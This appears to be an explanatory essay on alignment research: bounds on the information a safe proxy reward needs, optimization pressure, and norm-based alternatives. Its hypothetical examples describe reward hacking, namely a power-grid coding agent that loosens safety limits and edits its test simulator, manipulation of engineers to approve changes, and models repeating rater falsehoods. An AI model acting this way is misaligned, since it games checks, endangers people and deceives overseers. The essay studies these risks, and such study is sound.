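Maximizing a slightly wrong goal can therefore lead to a near miss or a disaster, depending on how the goal is related to the right answer. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, March 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, maximizing such a goal leads to disaster unless the goal contains a very large amount of information about what people want.

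### A capable agent with an arbitrary goal

In the model, the designer's true reward gives every possible outcome a number between −1 and 1. An outcome is the whole course of events that follows, which for a coding agent includes every future request, data file and log. The designer can't write the true reward down, so the agent gets a proxy reward, such as a reward model fitted to comparisons. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

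Both rewards depend only on outcomes, which the paper calls "consequentialist". The theorem doesn't cover goals that judge actions directly, as when a model learns to imitate what people do. It uses four further terms:

- The *contemporary value* is the best average true reward of any policy that contains no information about the environment or about what people want. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
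- The *primordial value* is the best average true reward that a capable agent achieves by maximizing a goal that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the right images.
- The *safety threshold* is a level between these two values. The paper calls average performance below it catastrophic.
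- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that understands the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face.

Pursuing an arbitrary goal can be much worse than acting at random. Suppose a robot could run 100,000 programs, and 99,000 of them leave it lying on the floor, which is worth 0.5. The other 1,000 programs each lead to a different outcome, of which 10 are worth 1 and 990 are worth 0. A program picked at random is worth about 0.5 on average. But an agent with an arbitrary goal ranks the 1,001 outcomes rather than the 100,000 programs. Lying on the floor is only one of those outcomes, so the agent almost always prefers a different one, and the outcome it chooses is worth about 0.01 on average.

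Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that maintains software for a power grid. Its proxy reward counts outages and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent therefore loosens the limits and edits the simulator so the code still passes. An incompetent agent would probably fail to get such changes accepted. The designer could forbid each trick after discovering it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

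### The bound and why it holds

The theorem gives a lower limit on the information that a safe proxy reward must contain:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V ‖ B)

Here p is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, and V is the safety threshold. B is a baseline term, the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward under the same arbitrary goal. The KL divergence compares two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities V and B:

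KL(V ‖ B) = V log₂(V/B) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − B))

The information is the number of bits the proxy reward provides about the true reward. It doesn't matter whether the designer supplies this information through code, written principles or comparisons.

Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case in which every outcome is either safe, with a reward of 1, or unsafe, with a reward of 0. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, and that the designer wants the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time. An agent with an arbitrary goal would reach a safe outcome 1% of the time, and B can be just 0.01 here.

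1. Give every outcome one of a million colours at random. Then draw one colour, and let the agent attain only outcomes of that colour. Each outcome still has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable.
2. The agent picks the outcome of that colour with the highest proxy reward. The proxy reward therefore determines a favourite for each of the million colours, and the designer must fix it before the draw.
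3. For the agent to be safe half the time, half the favourites must be safe on average. Without any information about the true reward, only 1% would be. Raising a favourite's chance of being safe from 1% to 50% takes at least KL(0.5 ‖ 0.01) bits, or about 2.33.
4. The outcomes' rewards are independent, so information about one colour is no help with another, and the bits for all the colours add up. Concentrating the information on a few colours doesn't reduce the total, because KL divergence is convex. The designer therefore needs at least 2.33 million bits.

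A designer who knew the colour in advance would need only 2.33 bits. The other bits are needed to prepare for situations the designer can't foresee. Marklund and colleagues compare the proxy reward to a contingency plan, a list of safe outcomes long enough that the agent can probably attain one.

### What the numbers depend on

These inputs are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real task. The bound changes with them as follows:

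| Safety threshold | Baseline term | Attainability | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a million | 2.3 million |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | one in a million | 0.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.0001 | one in a million | 5.6 million |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a thousand | 2,300 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | one in a billion | 2.3 billion |

A pairwise comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. In the first row, the designer would therefore need at least 2.3 million comparisons. If people pick the better option only 73% of the time, each comparison carries at most about 0.16 bits, which raises the number to about 15 million. A large company could collect that many, but in the last row the designer would need billions. How much the theorem matters in practice therefore depends mainly on attainability.

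Marklund and colleagues write that, in practice, specifying one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than specifying one in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes fewer than seven bits, however long its full description is.

With a safety threshold of 0.5, the KL factor reaches a terabyte only if the baseline term is about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. That could be realistic if outcomes are arbitrary strings of data, because nearly all such strings are gibberish. But then a short instruction to avoid gibberish would exclude nearly all the bad outcomes. The theorem rules this out by assuming that what the designer says about some outcomes reveals nothing about the rest.

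### Whether similar outcomes help

Aouad and colleagues also assumed that rewards are independent across outcomes when they derived their upper limit on the value of comparisons. The assumption is just as unrealistic here, because two logs that differ only in one timestamp are almost certainly equally good.

Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but p is now the attainability of the most attainable group, where a group's attainability is the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in it.

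Larger groups should be easier to reach, which would lower the bound, but Marklund and colleagues reply that similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. In the extreme case, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. If the result of each action is also certain, a group is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 2.3 million bits.

At the opposite extreme, suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one of them 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

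Real cases fall somewhere between the two. When a power station fails, many outcomes become unattainable at the same time. But an agent that can't produce one exact log can usually produce another that differs in some trivial detail, which supports the lower figure. Still, a group can't be as broad as "the grid has no outages", because that includes cases where the agent has disabled the safety limits. The argument that generalization "is unlikely to overcome the challenge" is therefore plausible for goals with many hidden exceptions, but the theorem doesn't establish it.

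### Whether the world already favours good outcomes

The theorem also assumes that whether an outcome is attainable is unrelated to whether it is good. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, November 2026) gives three reasons why the present world reflects what people want: people have already improved it, they continue to improve it, and they evolved to suit it. For example, people need oxygen and the air contains it, although nobody chose the oxygen level.

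If the present world is biased towards what people want, the outcomes attainable from it may be too. Suppose safe outcomes make up 1% of all outcomes but are 50 times as likely to be attainable as unsafe ones. About a third of the attainable outcomes are then safe, so an agent with an arbitrary goal has about that chance of reaching a safe one, instead of 1%.

This reply works best for agents of limited power. An agent that can only edit a company's software starts from a working company and can't change it much. The more an agent can change, the less its starting point restricts it, so the independence assumption becomes more reasonable for the very capable agents the theorem is about.

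A third assumption is that the designer fixes the goal before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption by letting the agent ask questions and receive feedback as it learns. In the example with colours, a designer who gave feedback after the draw would have to consider only one colour. Marklund and colleagues leave open when feedback is enough to prevent a catastrophe. Feedback can't help if the agent does irreversible damage before receiving it, or if people can't tell which outcomes are good.

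### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a goal with very little information can still be useful if the agent doesn't pursue it too hard. They call this Goldilocks' law. Their agent maximizes

λ × expected proxy reward − KL(agent's choices ‖ uninformed choices)

where λ is the optimization pressure. This is the usual objective with a KL penalty, and λ plays the role of 1/τ. The reference is a random choice among the policies that look best to someone with no information.

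The robot with 100,000 programs shows how the pressure matters. Suppose the proxy reward gives each of the 10 excellent outcomes a score of 2 but mistakenly gives one ruinous outcome 2.2. All other outcomes, including lying on the floor, get 0. The robot starts by choosing programs at random.

| Optimization pressure λ | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.15 |
| 40 | 0.003 |

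Under moderate pressure, the 10 excellent outcomes together outweigh the single mistake. As the pressure grows, the small difference between 2 and 2.2 matters more, until the robot almost always chooses the ruinous outcome.

The proof of the law uses a proxy reward equal to a tiny multiple of the true reward plus random noise. The smaller the multiple, the less information the proxy contains about the true reward. When λ is close to zero, the average true reward rises at a rate equal to the multiple times the variance of the policies' true values. This rate is positive as long as some policies are better than others, so a small amount of pressure always helps.

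The law guarantees that, for any amount of information, some proxy reward at some level of pressure improves on the uninformed policies. The improvement may be tiny, and a particular reward model may not achieve it. The law also doesn't show a designer how to find the right pressure. Gao and colleagues measured a rise and fall with the same shape, but they started from a trained language model, which is far more useful than a random policy.

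### A new definition of catastrophe

The November paper replaces both of the values on which the theorem's idea of a catastrophe rests. In place of the contemporary value, Marklund and colleagues use the *baseline value*, which is what happens if nobody deploys the agent. In place of the primordial value, they use the *orthogonal value*, the average value of a course of events that is independent of what people want and that the shortest possible computer program can describe. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

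V ≤ η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase performs slightly below the baseline. This is harmful, but it is catastrophic only for values of η close to 0. An agent that undoes half the difference between the two values is 0.5-catastrophic. Marklund and colleagues do not use the worst possible outcome as the lower reference point, because a malicious agent would aim for it. People who cut down a rainforest harm its animals, but far less than if they set out to torture them.

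In the simplest example, an agent moves around a 48-by-48 grid with one square to seek and one to avoid. The baseline value is about 7.8. Of this, 4.1 comes from starting near the good square, thanks to past human effort, and 3.7 from people continuing to move closer. The orthogonal value is zero, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

In a second example, people have spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A program that fills a billion cells with random blocks needs only 12 symbols beyond the standard opening and closing code. The result would almost certainly contain no parks or buildings, and it would also be very unlikely to contain the city the designer would hate most, in which every building looks like a giant spider. The argument that every program this short would destroy the city is informal but convincing, because describing a good city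 surely takes more than 12 symbols.

Marklund and colleagues first defined the lower value by what a fully competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, and used such a definition in an early version of the March paper. They now call it "problematic" because it relies on facts about the environment that aren't obvious. Even if an agent with an unrelated goal did little damage, the old definition would count the result as a catastrophe. Replacing the primordial value with the orthogonal value wouldn't weaken the theorem, since under its assumptions every outcome unrelated to what people want has the same average reward.

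### Learning what people want from text

Large language models train on terabytes of human writing before they train on any comparisons. The 2.3 million bits in the first row of the table are about 290 kilobytes, roughly the plain text of a short novel. Only the part of the writing that bears on what people want counts towards the bound, but even a small part could be enough. Comparisons then need to supply much less information. If a model has already learned 1,000 possible meanings of "helpful", picking out the right one takes about ten bits.

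This is a strong reply to the idea that developers can't supply enough information. Text also conveys general concepts, so it helps most where it is least realistic to assume that outcomes are independent. Someone who has read about power cuts knows that disabling safety limits is dangerous, even if no comparison covered it.

A model's knowledge of people helps only if it affects the goal the model maximizes. A model may be able to predict that engineers would object to looser safety limits, even though its reward depends only on outages and test results. Knowledge of people can even make a bad goal more harmful, because it helps the model predict which mistakes raters will make. If raters believe a common falsehood, a model that knows the truth can still learn to repeat the falsehood.

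Text also does little to settle the extreme cases where moral views diverge, like Alexander's train lines. Utilitarians, religious believers and defenders of strict rules have all written at length about these cases, and a model trained on their writing learns what each view implies but not which one to follow. Pretraining therefore makes lack of information much less of a problem, but it doesn't by itself determine which outcome is best in unfamiliar situations.

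### Agents that don't maximize an evaluation

The AI researcher Alex Turner argues that developers shouldn't build agents that search for whatever plan gets the highest evaluation. Suppose an agent's task is to make diamonds, and a learned grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce. If the agent maximizes the grader's estimate, it will favor a plan that makes the grader wrongly predict a huge number of diamonds over a plan that would produce more diamonds but gets a lower estimate.

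Turner contrasts this agent with a child who values working hard. The child makes plans that involve hard work, but isn't trying to make plans that score well on some inner test. He would refuse a plan that merely tricked him into believing he had worked hard. On this view, values influence which plans an agent thinks of and how it chooses among them. They therefore don't need a perfect definition that withstands a search through every possible plan, and people can love their parents without one.

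An agent that considers only a few plans can be less likely to choose a badly overrated one. Suppose a grader badly overrates one plan in a million. An agent that considers three ordinary plans will come across an overrated one about three times in a million decisions. An agent that searches a billion plans will find about a thousand, and will choose one of them if it scores highest. The theorem doesn't apply to the first agent, because that agent never finds the best attainable outcome according to its goal.

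However, considering only three plans is safe only if the process that produces them is safe. A very capable agent's plans come from habits of thought that training has already selected. If developers accidentally rewarded pictures of diamonds, the agent may have learned to value pictures, and it could fill the world with them without searching for errors in a grader. Turner's argument identifies a real danger in one design, but any other design still has to give the agent the right values. Small errors in those values may do less harm than small errors in a grader, but nobody has shown how much less.

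Today's systems don't clearly fit the theorem's description either. Developers usually train a model for a limited time, then deploy it with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a model doesn't explicitly maximize a goal when people use it, and they consider it an open question when it might behave as if it did.

### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that a machine should maximize people's preferences. In their view, raters comparing answers in RLHF are judging them on a particular criterion, such as how well they follow instructions, rather than expressing overall preferences. A reward model can represent those judgements well in a narrow setting, where people are willing to trade off cost against quality or correctness against length. It is unlikely to work in other settings,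 because the raters never judged them.

Tan and colleagues propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that the people it affects would negotiate. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road. A general assistant should admit when it is unsure what someone wants, leave hard choices to the user, and avoid harming others. Following a limited set of norms also takes less information than inferring everyone's preferences.

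In the power grid example, the rule "never change a safety threshold without an engineer's approval" takes about 500 bits to write down, even without compression. It blocks the dangerous act no matter what future the agent expects, so the designer doesn't need to list the safe outcomes. The theorem's bound doesn't apply to this rule because the rule restricts actions.

But rules leave gaps, and an agent that still maximizes the number of days without an outage will look for the best plan the rules allow. It might recalibrate the sensors instead of changing the thresholds, or persuade a tired engineer to approve the change. Norms protect people much better if the agent treats them as part of doing its job well rather than as obstacles to a high score.

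Tan and colleagues recognise a version of this problem. An assistant that gets a different reward function for each request, but cares about its total reward, has a reason to steer users towards requests that are easy to satisfy. They suggest an agent that ranks courses of action only when they involve the same sequence of requests, and has no preference between one sequence and another. Such an agent would do each task well without trying to influence which tasks it gets. They admit that it is still unclear how to build one at scale.

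People may also fail to agree on the norms. Tan and colleagues reply that minimum standards should be much easier to agree on than a single ranking of every possible outcome, and they are probably right. But rules about actions also lack some of the appeal of outcome-based goals. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to do it, but can't write rules in advance for steps that nobody has thought of.
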